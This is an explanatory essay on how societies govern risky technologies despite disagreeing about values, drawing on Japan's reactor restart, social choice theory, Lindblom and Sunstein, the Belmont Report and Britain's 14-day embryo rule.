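# Governing high-risk technologies when societies disagree about values

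## What does it mean to govern a technology without agreed values?

Technology governance is the use of political, economic and administrative authority over how a society develops, spreads and operates a technology. This definition, roughly the one Winickoff and Pfotenhauer give in a chapter for the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly rich democracies), covers company practice, technical standards and custom as well as law. Some technologies are dangerous enough that governments do not leave them to custom: nuclear reactors, new medicines, research on human embryos, engineered organisms and polluting industry. Governments have licensed, limited, priced and banned such technologies even though citizens have never agreed on how much safety is worth, who should carry a danger for whose benefit, or whether anyone ought to do some of these things at all.

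### A reactor in Niigata

On 21 January 2026, operators restarted the No. 6 reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station by capacity, in Japan's Niigata Prefecture. The reactor had been idle for almost fourteen years. The prefecture's governor had approved the restart in November, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). The station's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant* reported that commercial operation began on 16 April, after alarms had twice led TEPCO to halt the reactor, and that the electricity goes to the Tokyo region, hundreds of kilometres away. People who live near the plant welcome the jobs. They also worry about safety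 and whether they could evacuate after a big earthquake, according to LBC's *World's largest nuclear reactor restarts for first time since Fukushima disaster*.

Part of this dispute is about facts, such as how likely a serious accident is in a given year, how much radiation would reach the town, and whether the roads would still be open. The answers are hard to get, but they do not depend on anyone's values. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts the projected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island in 1979 at zero and those from Fukushima at close to zero. It attributes the low Fukushima figure to the authorities' quick evacuation of the surrounding towns. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and projections add about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. For comparison, the article cites an estimate of 13,200 deaths from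 coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

Those figures should influence someone who opposes reactors because they expect mass casualties. They are weaker evidence about Kashiwazaki-Kariwa than they seem, since three accidents elsewhere reveal little about one station that an earthquake damaged in 2007. Residents may also doubt the data, since LBC reported that another Japanese utility had falsified seismic data during a safety screening. That doubt is a factual disagreement with the regulator that better calculations will not resolve.

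Even if everyone in Niigata and Tokyo accepted the same probability and the same casualty estimate, the quarrel over the plant would continue. A count of radiation deaths leaves out the roughly 160,000 people who fled Fukushima and the areas that remain unlivable, which Yamaguchi (2026) describes in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. Niigata also bears the risk of generating power for Tokyo. Keeping the plant shut harms people too, though less severely, because households that buy from TEPCO pay at least 10% more than customers of two utilities that have restarted more reactors. And the pool that holds the No. 6 reactor's spent fuel is 88% full, while Japan has no permanent site for the waste, so the problem will pass to people who have had no say.

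This second kind of dispute is a value disagreement. People disagree about what matters and how much, and would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts. This definition also provides a useful test for identifying value disagreements, even though real disputes rarely separate cleanly into questions of fact and questions of value. For example, someone who decides to measure an accident in deaths and leave out lost homes has made a value choice before calculating anything.

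### The tools and their names

When TEPCO sells electricity to a household in Tokyo, both sides agree to the deal, but a Kashiwazaki resident who would have to flee a nuclear accident is not part of it. Economists call this risk an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal. Coal smoke is another example, as is the business that a power station brings to local shops. Externalities are the usual reason for governing a technology, because buyers and sellers have little reason to consider them.

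A government can regulate a technology before it causes harm or impose liability afterward. Regulation sets conditions that a company must meet before it may proceed. For example, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's No. 6 reactor passed Japan's safety tests in 2017, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred it from operating in 2021 over serious safeguarding problems and lifted the ban in 2023. Liability makes whoever caused the harm compensate the people who suffered it, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. To regulate, officials must know in advance what could go wrong. They need to know less under liability, but a victim must be able to prove the cause and the defendant must be able to pay. The bill can be very large. Cleaning up Fukushima Daiichi, for example, is estimated to cost 22 trillion yen.

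An oversight body, such as the Nuclear Regulation Authority, is a public body with legal or delegated power to license, inspect, refuse or advise on a technology. A market mechanism manages risk through prices, tradable permits, liability or insurance instead of direct commands. Liability counts as a market mechanism because the threat of damages gives people a financial reason to be careful.

A decision has legitimacy when people who think it wrong still have good reason to accept it as binding. Common sources of legitimacy include elections, open hearings, published reasons and a right of appeal. Investigators of the Fukushima disaster criticised TEPCO for collusion with the safety authorities, and a licence from such an authority gives unwilling neighbours little reason to accept it. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer apply the demand for legitimacy to designers as well as regulators. They argue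 that a technology's design can bind people much as a law does, so the public needs some democratic control over it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Whichever tool a government picks, it also has to decide when to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to say which change to make. Years of use reveal the effects, but by then companies have invested and customers have arranged their lives around the product, so change is slow and expensive. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer point out that an early rule may also close off designs that nobody has yet explored.

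The distribution of benefits and harms makes the timing problem worse. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms arrive late and are spread thinly over everyone, so its supporters usually organise before its opponents do.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension is real but seldom prevented effective control. Regulators coped well where the technology was new but the harm took a familiar route. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known chemicals, and chemists know where those go. Regulators also coped where engineers could build caution into the system, as in aviation and in nuclear power, with several layers of backup at a limited number of sites under skilled operators. Nuclear power had been Collingridge's strongest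 example, so this success counts against the severe version of his thesis. The harder cases involve newly discovered causes of harm, harms that depend on how people react to the technology, and broad capabilities without clear boundaries. Even in the successful cases, catching up late counts as success only if the delay does no irreversible damage, which will not always be true.

Japan after 2011 fits the moderate version. It shut down all its reactors decades after building them, so late control was possible, but it had serious drawbacks. By June 2026, only 15 of the 54 reactors had restarted, and the spent fuel remained.

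A society that agreed on values would still face this dilemma, but disagreement probably makes it worse. While the facts are uncertain, each side can assume whatever suits it. By the time the facts are clear, some of the parties have a lot of money at stake.

### Why not settle the values first?

If timing is the trouble, a society might try to agree on its values before the technology arrives, so that officials would only need to apply them. They would need a specification of values, an explicit statement of goals and their relative weights that is complete enough to decide cases. People who try to write down values for an AI system to follow are after something similar. Getting such a specification from a divided public is harder than it sounds, partly for mathematical reasons.

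Suppose three groups of equal size must choose between a ban on a new technology (B), a licence system (L) and free use (F). Residents near the test site fear the technology, so they prefer a ban, then licences, then free use. Engineers want licences, but prefer free use to a ban. Small firms want free use, but prefer a ban on everybody to a licence that only their large rivals can afford.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
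|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Ban | Licence | Free use |
| Engineers | Licence | Free use | Ban |
| Small firms | Free use | Ban | Licence |

If the options are put to a vote in pairs, the ban beats the licence by two to one, because residents and small firms prefer it. The licence beats free use with the votes of residents and engineers, and free use beats the ban with the votes of engineers and small firms. Each group's ranking is sensible, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the public as a whole has no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785.

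A chair who controls the order of votes can use this cycle to choose the winner. If the ban (B) meets the licence (L) first, B wins that vote and then loses to F. If L meets F first, L wins and then loses to B. If F meets B first, F wins and then loses to L. In each case, the option left out of the first vote wins.

It would be convenient if majority voting were simply a bad method with a better one available. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that the problem goes deeper. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, he asked five things of any procedure that turns individual rankings into a social one:

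- It must work whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- It must produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree.
- The social order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of some further option.
- Nobody may be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's.

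With three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

A standard proof uses the circle above. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree. Everybody together is decisive, by the third condition. If residents and engineers together are decisive, society puts L above F, because both groups do. If society also puts B above F, the residents have won that pair against everyone else. If it does not, society ranks F at least as high as B and L above F, so it must rank L above B, and the engineers have won that pair alone. Either way, a smaller coalition has prevailed. By the fourth condition, that coalition prevails whenever opinion on the pair divides in the same way, and a further step extends this to all pairs. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive coalition to one person, which the fifth condition forbids.

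The theorem covers only procedures that must handle any set of opinions and may use only people's rankings of the options. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as some writers did following the political scientist William Riker, that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Much of the later work is about what happens when one of those restrictions is lifted.

### Three commissioners

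A legislature might avoid all this by setting the standard itself and appointing a small commission to apply it. Suppose the law allows a technology only if it is both safe and beneficial, and all three commissioners fully accept that rule.

| | Safe? | Beneficial? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commissioner 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Commissioner 3 | Yes | No | No |
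| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each commissioner is consistent, but the commission votes two to one that the technology is safe, two to one that it is beneficial, and two to one to refuse it. This is the discursive dilemma, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986 for a three-judge court deciding a contract case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* works through that example.

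The commission can vote on the two findings and derive its decision from them, but it then approves a technology that two of its three members would refuse. If it instead votes only on approval, it cannot publish majority findings that support its decision. Voting on the findings also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Commissioner 3, who wants a refusal, could get one by calling the technology unsafe against her own judgment. The commission would never contradict itself here if it adopted only conclusions that more than two thirds of its members support, but with three members that means unanimity, and in this case it would decide nothing.

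The commissioners share a standard but disagree about how it applies. Agreement on principles, even if a society could reach it, would therefore not guarantee a coherent set of decisions.

### How far the difficulty reaches

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, found in 1948 that majority voting does not go in circles when opinion lies along one line. The options might run from strict to lax, such as a ban, licensing and free use. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With such preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting ranks the options consistently, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

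The small firms break the pattern because they prefer both ends of the line to the middle. Reordering the options does not help. As Morreau (2025) observes about Condorcet's example in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, every option is somebody's last choice, but when preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is never anyone's last choice. If the small firms made the licence their second choice instead of the ban, the cycle would disappear. The licence would beat the ban with the votes of engineers and small firms, and it would beat free use with the votes of residents and engineers.

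Much therefore depends on whether people see the dispute as a single question of how strict to be, as they sometimes do. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, they would have to place accident risk, electricity bills, local jobs and nuclear waste on one scale, and there is no obvious way to do that. Even so, circular majority preferences may not be common. Large electorates would often have them if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but fairly small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

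Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, took another way out. Arrow let people submit only rankings, with nothing about how strongly they felt. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each person's strength of feeling is not enough by itself; the measurements must also be comparable between people. Once they are, procedures exist that meet the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Imagine a trustworthy scale of welfare from 0 to 10 and these scores for the three groups:

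| Group | Ban | Licence | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Engineers | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Small firms | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the circle is gone. A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, ranks free use first. Someone who follows John Rawls in putting the worst-off first (Rawls himself counted basic goods such as rights and income, not welfare) ranks the licence first. Both rankings are complete and consistent, but they differ. Sen's route escapes Arrow's theorem, but the value disagreement remains as a choice between adding up welfare and protecting the worst-off. Somebody also has to build the scale that this route needs.

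People may be less divided than this suggests. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson argues that every society already relies on near-consensus beliefs, which the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported freedom of speech, equal access to civil rights and physical safety, among other principles, and over 80% supported access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy. Nelson traces agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration to such shared values.

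The survey is good evidence that Americans endorse much the same list of values, but people can share a list without ranking the values on it the same way. The residents, engineers and small firms could all endorse "safety" and "economic opportunity" and still produce the circle, because they differ over how much of one to give up for the other. Nelson concedes that the pursuit of liberty can come at the expense of equality. Public values seem more useful for ruling out options, since one that violates something nearly everyone cares deeply about can be rejected before the hard comparisons begin.

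The philosopher Isaiah Berlin doubted that those comparisons always have an answer. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" he argued that people have many goals, that these goals conflict, and that no single measure can settle every conflict between them. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. For example, a resident may be unable to say whether keeping her family's village matters more than cheap power for the region. Taking one yen off everybody's bill plainly would not settle the question for her, though it would if she valued the two exactly equally. So neither option is better than, worse than or equal to the other.

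If Berlin is right, some of the scores in the table above do not exist. Sen's method requires comparing welfare between people and, where welfare has several dimensions, between those dimensions too. One could object that people already trade safety against money whenever they buy a cheaper car. Berlin could answer that such choices don't measure the relative value of safety and money, and that the same person may choose differently tomorrow without having made a mistake. Neither argument is conclusive, but a regulator who claims to have found the correct rate for trading a village against an electricity bill is making a strong claim.

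A divided society therefore can't count on a complete ranking of its options that holds for any opinions its members bring. Most decisions about technology require far less. The governor of Niigata had to approve or refuse one reactor, and majority voting between two options satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Somebody still has to choose which two options reach the vote, and the circle shows how much power that gives them. People also don't need to share the same reasons for accepting a rule. The political scientist Charles Lindblom and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein each used this idea as the basis for a theory of how divided societies decide.

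## How can people agree on a rule when they disagree about the reasons?

### Root and branch

Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) describes two ways an administrator could make policy on inflation.

In the "root" method, the administrator first lists every value that matters, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth a given amount of another. She then lists every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing controls, uses economic theory to predict the effects of each, and picks the one that scores highest on those values. Cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each effect, is similar.

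This method requires people to specify their values, which a divided public can't be counted on to do. Elections don't settle the matter either. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), Lindblom pointed out that people who vote for a candidate may dislike her foreign policy, and that most budget choices never come up in a campaign. People also disagree about which things are goals and which are only means. One legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them only as a way to full employment. Even if people agreed on values, Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons required, since the US federal budget then ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings.

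Under the "branch" method, the administrator starts from the current policy. She picks one main aim, such as steady prices, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, looking only at where they differ. If her choice turns out badly, she makes another small change. Lindblom compared her to a car buyer who finds out what he values by choosing among the cars on offer, without first calculating the worth of speed, looks and status. Similarly, most people can't say how much inflation they would accept in return for lower unemployment, but they can choose between two policies that offer different amounts of each.

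An administrator who uses the root method can show that her policy is good by showing that it achieves the stated objectives, but this test fails if her colleagues reject those objectives. In the section of the 1959 article headed *The Test of 'Good' Policy*, Lindblom proposed that under the branch method the test is agreement on the policy itself. In his example, liberals in Congress reportedly supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives because they wanted unions to stop demanding private pensions. Labour mediators similarly described disputants who could agree on a settlement but never on the criteria for one.

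Lindblom went further and argued that objectives have no final authority except that people agree on them, so the root method rests on agreement too. This argument seems hasty, because people who agree on an objective can still discover that a policy fails to achieve it, a check they lose if they agree only on the policy. Lindblom himself wrote in 1961 that officials often agree because they share a prejudice or have all missed the same problem. Such agreement is poor evidence that a policy is good, though it does show that a divided group can act.

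### Who looks after the neglected values?

An official who uses the branch method deliberately leaves out important consequences. Lindblom defended this by arguing that somebody else will attend to them. *Assessing incrementalism* summarises his claim that every important value or interest has a watchdog, and that together these watchdogs often take fuller account of society's values than any single planner could.

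Lindblom gives the example of a highway-building programme in which nobody weighs all the affected values together. The president's advisers think about defence, congestion and economic growth. They ignore toll-road profits and each state's share of federal money, so the toll-road authorities and the states complain to Congress and win changes. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for remedies.

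Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Sometimes a group acts and others adapt to what it has done. Sometimes it avoids a policy that would hurt another group, partly for fear of retaliation. It may also persuade, bargain, threaten or form alliances. Lindblom thought policy made this way would usually respond more to values that are widely or strongly held. Since society has no agreed formula for weighing values, he saw no reason to think a planner's weights would be better. He also valued the power this process gives each group to set conditions for its continued consent to democratic government, although he admitted that this could turn into blackmail and gave the resistance to desegregation as a possible example.

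The argument depends on every interest having a watchdog, someone who will defend it, and on that watchdog acting in time. Lindblom accepted that a neglected value might move nobody to act for a decade. That delay matters little for church attendance but a great deal for irreversible harm. Some interests also have no watchdog. The people who will inherit the spent fuel from a reactor in Niigata can't lobby anyone yet, while current residents have a governor who can delay the reactor.

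### Sunstein's incomplete theories

Lindblom was mostly describing legislators and administrators, who can bargain. Judges have to give reasons, so they need to agree on at least some of them. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called their solution an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without trying to settle the deeper principle.

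Sunstein was most interested in cases where people agree on a particular outcome. For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on those species, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. People can likewise accept a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory without agreeing on what an embryo is.

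Sunstein's fullest example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some advisers wanted punishment to match what offenders deserve, but the members disagreed about how serious different crimes were. Others wanted to set sentences by how well they deter, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had been giving, and it gave specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

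People can also agree on abstract wording while disagreeing about what it means in practice. Nearly everyone opposes murder, yet people disagree about abortion. Legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety", without saying how large the margin should be.

These two forms work in opposite directions, so they suggest different advice for a group that is stuck. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, recommends that people who disagree about an abstraction move down to something more particular. One advantage he claims is that losing becomes easier to bear. When someone loses a case on narrow grounds, the court hasn't declared her whole outlook wrong, and she may win the next one.

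In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies all endorse the same principles of justice for their society's basic institutions, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. They might still disagree about many particular laws. Sunstein describes agreement on a particular law among people who may not share any such principles.

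Rawls contrasted his consensus with a modus vivendi, which is only a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe each believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and either side would have stopped once it was strong enough. We can therefore tell a truce from an agreement by asking what each party would do with more power. The three defenders of endangered species would keep their law. Old-age insurance is a less clear case, since conservatives who supported it to weaken union demands would have had less reason to support it once the unions were weak. Many political bargains probably mix conviction and convenience, and they last only as long as they remain convenient.

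### Eleven commissioners

The best-known case of people agreeing on rules while disagreeing about reasons comes from medical research. In July 1972 the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932, and had withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The commission had eleven members, of whom at most five could be scientists who had done research on people. The others included lawyers, ethicists and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women.

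Congress asked the commission for the basic ethical principles of research on people and for recommendations on particular groups, including children, prisoners and fetuses. The commission had to report on fetal research first, within about four months. The Supreme Court had legalised abortion nationwide only the year before, in *Roe v. Wade*. Congress had halted most federally funded research on living fetuses, before or after an abortion, until the commission reported.

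Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who consulted for the commission, later described its meetings in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They wrote that the members usually agreed on what researchers should be allowed to do in a given kind of case, but gave different reasons depending on their religion and profession. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members' confidence came from the cases. The commissioners would settle a clear case, change one feature, and ask whether the answer changed too. This is casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning by comparing cases. The book defends casuistry, so Jonsen and Toulmin had a reason to remember the meetings as they did.

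The commission's reports only partly support Jonsen and Toulmin's account. The commissioners were using general principles within months of starting work. Their May 1975 report on fetal research said that researchers should avoid or minimise harm, treat classes of subjects fairly, and respect people by obtaining informed consent. On the most disputed question, the commissioners agreed on a principle but disagreed about what followed from it, which is the reverse of the pattern Jonsen and Toulmin describe. The principle was that a fetus awaiting abortion deserves the same protection as one that will be born. Some argued that a drug given to the mother might not harm a fetus aborted within two weeks, though it could injure one that went on developing. Others replied that the woman might change her mind about the abortion. The commission left decisions on such proposals to a national review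 body.

David Louisell, a law professor on the commission, dissented from two of the recommendations. He accused his colleagues of sacrificing innocent human life to a supposed social need.

Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted much of the commission's statement of principles, also disputed the casuists' version. In the collection *Belmont Revisited* (2005), he reported that the transcripts show members moving constantly between principles and cases. He had a stake in the matter as a leading advocate of principles in medical ethics, but the 1975 report supports him and predates the dispute. Jonsen and Toulmin were still right that eleven people without a shared moral theory produced detailed recommendations that most of them could sign.

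### From Belmont to the ethics board

The commissioners took up the general principles in February 1976, during four days at Belmont House, a conference centre in Maryland. They had the fetal research report behind them and background papers from philosophers, including one by Beauchamp on distributive justice. They revised the text over the next two years, alongside their reports on prisoners and children, and the government published the Belmont Report in 1979. Each of its three principles comes with a practical counterpart:

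| Principle | What it asks | How researchers apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; increase benefits and reduce harms | Assessment of risks and benefits |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of subjects |

The commissioners did not rank the three principles, and they acknowledged that the principles would not settle every case. They gave the example of prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for research, but also that they be protected from the pressures of prison life, which may make volunteering less than free. A Kantian, a utilitarian and a Catholic can all endorse "respect for persons" partly because the phrase leaves this conflict unresolved. Belmont is therefore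 an agreement on abstract wording, while the commission's reports on particular groups were closer to agreements on outcomes.

In the United States, institutional review boards, the ethics committees of universities and hospitals, apply the wording to thousands of studies. The Public Health Service had required committee review since 1966, and federal regulations of 1981 drew on the commission's work to specify what a board must check. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members read the research plan and check whether the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they can, whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether subjects are chosen fairly, and whether the consent form includes what people need to know. A majority can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and the institution's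 managers cannot override a refusal.

Under the regulations, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A utilitarian might think those effects matter most. Excluding them makes agreement much easier, since members who disagree about whether a line of research is good for society can still agree that a consent form needs a clearer warning. Any debate about whether the research is good for society then has to happen outside the boards, and it may not happen at all.

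Even the narrower questions leave boards a lot to decide. A board may approve a study that offers a child no benefit if the risk is "minimal", meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or a routine check-up. It may approve a minor increase over minimal risk only for research on the child's own disorder or condition. Anything riskier needs special federal approval. In a 2004 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Seema Shah and colleagues asked 188 board chairs to classify common procedures. For an allergy skin test, 23% said minimal risk, 43% said a minor increase, and 27% said more than that. These were survey answers, not real decisions, and a full board might have corrected a chair's unusual judgment. Still, the results suggest that families at different hospitals could get different answers under the same rule.

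### Where such agreements go wrong

Sunstein pointed out that when legislators settle for vague wording, the people who later decide what it means never took part in the agreement. Leaving the decision to them can be sensible, because a board reviewing an actual study knows things that Congress could not. But legislators can also take credit for requiring "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to face the people who think the margin is too wide or too thin.

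An agreement can also hide whom it disadvantages, a problem that Lindblom's account of old-age insurance understates. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers, and with them a majority of the country's Black workers, who had little voice in the Congress that passed it. Liberals and conservatives could agree on the programme while the people it excluded were mostly absent. In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), his reply to twenty years of criticism, Lindblom was more pessimistic about the watchdogs. He conceded that interests take part on very unequal terms, with business in a privileged position, and that mutual adjustment is weak or absent on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and power.

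Critics also charged Lindblom with favouring whatever already exists. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli policy scholar, argued in 1964 that small changes make sense only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. A new technology can change both the problem and the means at once. *Lindblom's lament* adds that Lindblom paid little attention to the possibility of no change at all, though later work in psychology and political science has shown how strongly people hold to the status quo. The Sentencing Commission is open to the same criticism, since using an average of past sentences preserves whatever was wrong with them. Sunstein conceded that the Commission may have built in past ignorance, confusion or prejudice.

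Lindblom answered in 1979 that a quick series of small steps can change a society faster than a rare large reform, because each step provokes less resistance. He blamed the slowness of American politics on the many people who can veto a change, and thought they would block large reforms even more readily. This is a good answer where small steps add up, but the political scientist Paul Schulman had pointed out in 1975 that sometimes they don't. The American space programme needed a huge commitment before it could achieve anything, and half the money would not have produced half the benefit. Preventing a large harm can be similar. If a lake's fish die once pollution passes a certain level, modest cuts that never bring it below that level save none of them.

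Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching page on Lindblom's article, recommends choosing steps that keep future options open and setting dates for review. This helps when warning signs appear before the harm, but a review after an irreversible accident comes too late. In 1979 Lindblom accepted that speculative and even utopian thinking could usefully supplement small steps, though he still thought that doing better on complex problems usually meant practising incrementalism more skilfully.

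In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) judged that Lindblom's critique of the root method had stood up well, but that the branch method had almost disappeared as a complete strategy. Its separate shortcuts still thrive, according to Bendor, often alongside the formal optimisation that Lindblom distrusted. Policymakers seem to have combined parts of both methods.

Sunstein set limits on his argument. He wrote that a ban on work by people under twenty would be a bad rule even if everyone agreed on what it meant. He thought officials should challenge deep commitments that rest on plain errors of fact or deny basic human dignity. He also made his case mainly for judges, who are unelected and short of time. He saw no reason to avoid grand theories in democratic politics, and credited them with a part in the New Deal and the women's and environmental movements. An oversight body is somewhere between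 a court and a legislature, so it isn't clear how much of his advice it should follow.

His advice to move from the abstract to the particular also assumes that people will agree about the particulars. Louisell shared his colleagues' principle of equal protection but objected to what they would permit in the particular case. The commission could not resolve the disagreement by getting more specific, so it outvoted him.

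## Can an oversight body settle a moral dispute?

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often producing more embryos than a patient needs. Researchers wanted to study the spare embryos, which usually meant destroying them. Britain now faced a dispute much like the one that had divided the American commission over fetuses, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Warnock Committee also outvoted its dissenters, but its report led to a permanent authority that has licensed British embryo research since 1991.

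### A different question

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence or explained how the evidence shaped its advice. Some people held that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards. Others saw the early embryo as a cluster of cells and thought the likely medical benefits easily justified using it.

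In their 1984 report, the members declined to say when a person begins. They thought the question mixed fact with moral judgment, so they asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They concluded that the law should give the embryo a "special status", less than a person's, and allow research only under strict controls.

Critics on both sides called this an evasion because they could not see how to decide whether an embryo deserves protection without first deciding what it is. They had a point, since a rule that lets researchers destroy embryos to gain knowledge already assumes that embryos are not persons. Nobody would accept such a rule for newborn babies. But the committee did not have to say why an embryo counts for less, or when it starts to count fully, so members who disagreed about those questions could still sign what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

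Cavaliere describes the committee's approach as moral relativism, which seems too strong. Someone can believe her opponents are wrong about embryos and still think a law that binds them all should take account of their views.

### Why fourteen days?

The compromise needed a cut-off. The committee considered the fifth day after fertilisation, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed the fourteenth. The primitive streak, a line of cells along which the body starts to organise itself, appears at about that time. Until it appears, one embryo can split into twins or two can merge into one, so nobody can be sure how many individuals an embryo will become.

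The members also wanted to rule out pain. Chan (2018) explains in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* that they started from around day 17, when the nervous system begins to develop, and subtracted a few days to be safe. A limit in days is also practical, because laboratory staff can count the days and an inspector can check their records.

None of this shows that a person exists on day 15, and Chan argues that the committee never meant to show it. Critics from both camps called the line arbitrary, since embryos of 13 and 15 days hardly differ. Supporters of research concluded that there should be no time limit, and opponents that the research should be banned entirely. The critics were right that development is gradual, but the same complaint applies to speed limits and the voting age. A law that allows the early part of a gradual process and forbids the rest has to set a specific cutoff.

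Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all embryo research. Four more objected to creating embryos specifically for research, so the committee approved that practice by only nine to seven. Its report did not end the dispute. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of an early stage of a bill that would have banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. The government later gave Parliament a choice between a ban and licensed research up to 14 days. In April 1990 MPs, free to vote by conscience, chose the research option, which the committee had largely designed, by 364 to 193.

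Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody may keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act treats as happening by the end of day 14, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. Breaking this limit is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Within the limit, researchers need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which also licenses fertility clinics. The HFEA's chair, deputy chair and at least half of its other members must be neither doctors nor embryo researchers.

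### How the HFEA decides

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA for permission to edit genes in embryos left over from IVF. She wanted to learn which genes an embryo needs in its first week.

An applicant to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) first describes the project, its purpose and the embryos it would use, and names a person who will be legally responsible for the work. The applicant also needs approval from a research ethics committee, which checks what donors will read before they consent. The HFEA sends the proposal to an outside scientist, who advises whether the research is sound and whether it requires human embryos. Inspectors visit the laboratory and report on its staff, records and consent forms.

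A licence committee of HFEA members then checks all this against the Act. The research must be necessary or desirable for a purpose on a statutory list, such as understanding miscarriage, infertility or serious disease. The use of embryos must also be necessary, so the committee should reject a project that could use mice or cell lines instead. The committee can refuse a licence, or grant one for up to three years and attach conditions. Unsuccessful applicants can appeal. Inspectors return after a licence is granted, and donors can withdraw consent until researchers use their embryos.

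The committee approved Niakan's application in January 2016, on condition that she obtained ethics approval for the editing before she began. Implanting an edited embryo would have been a crime. Her team then disabled a gene called *OCT4* and studied how early development changed.

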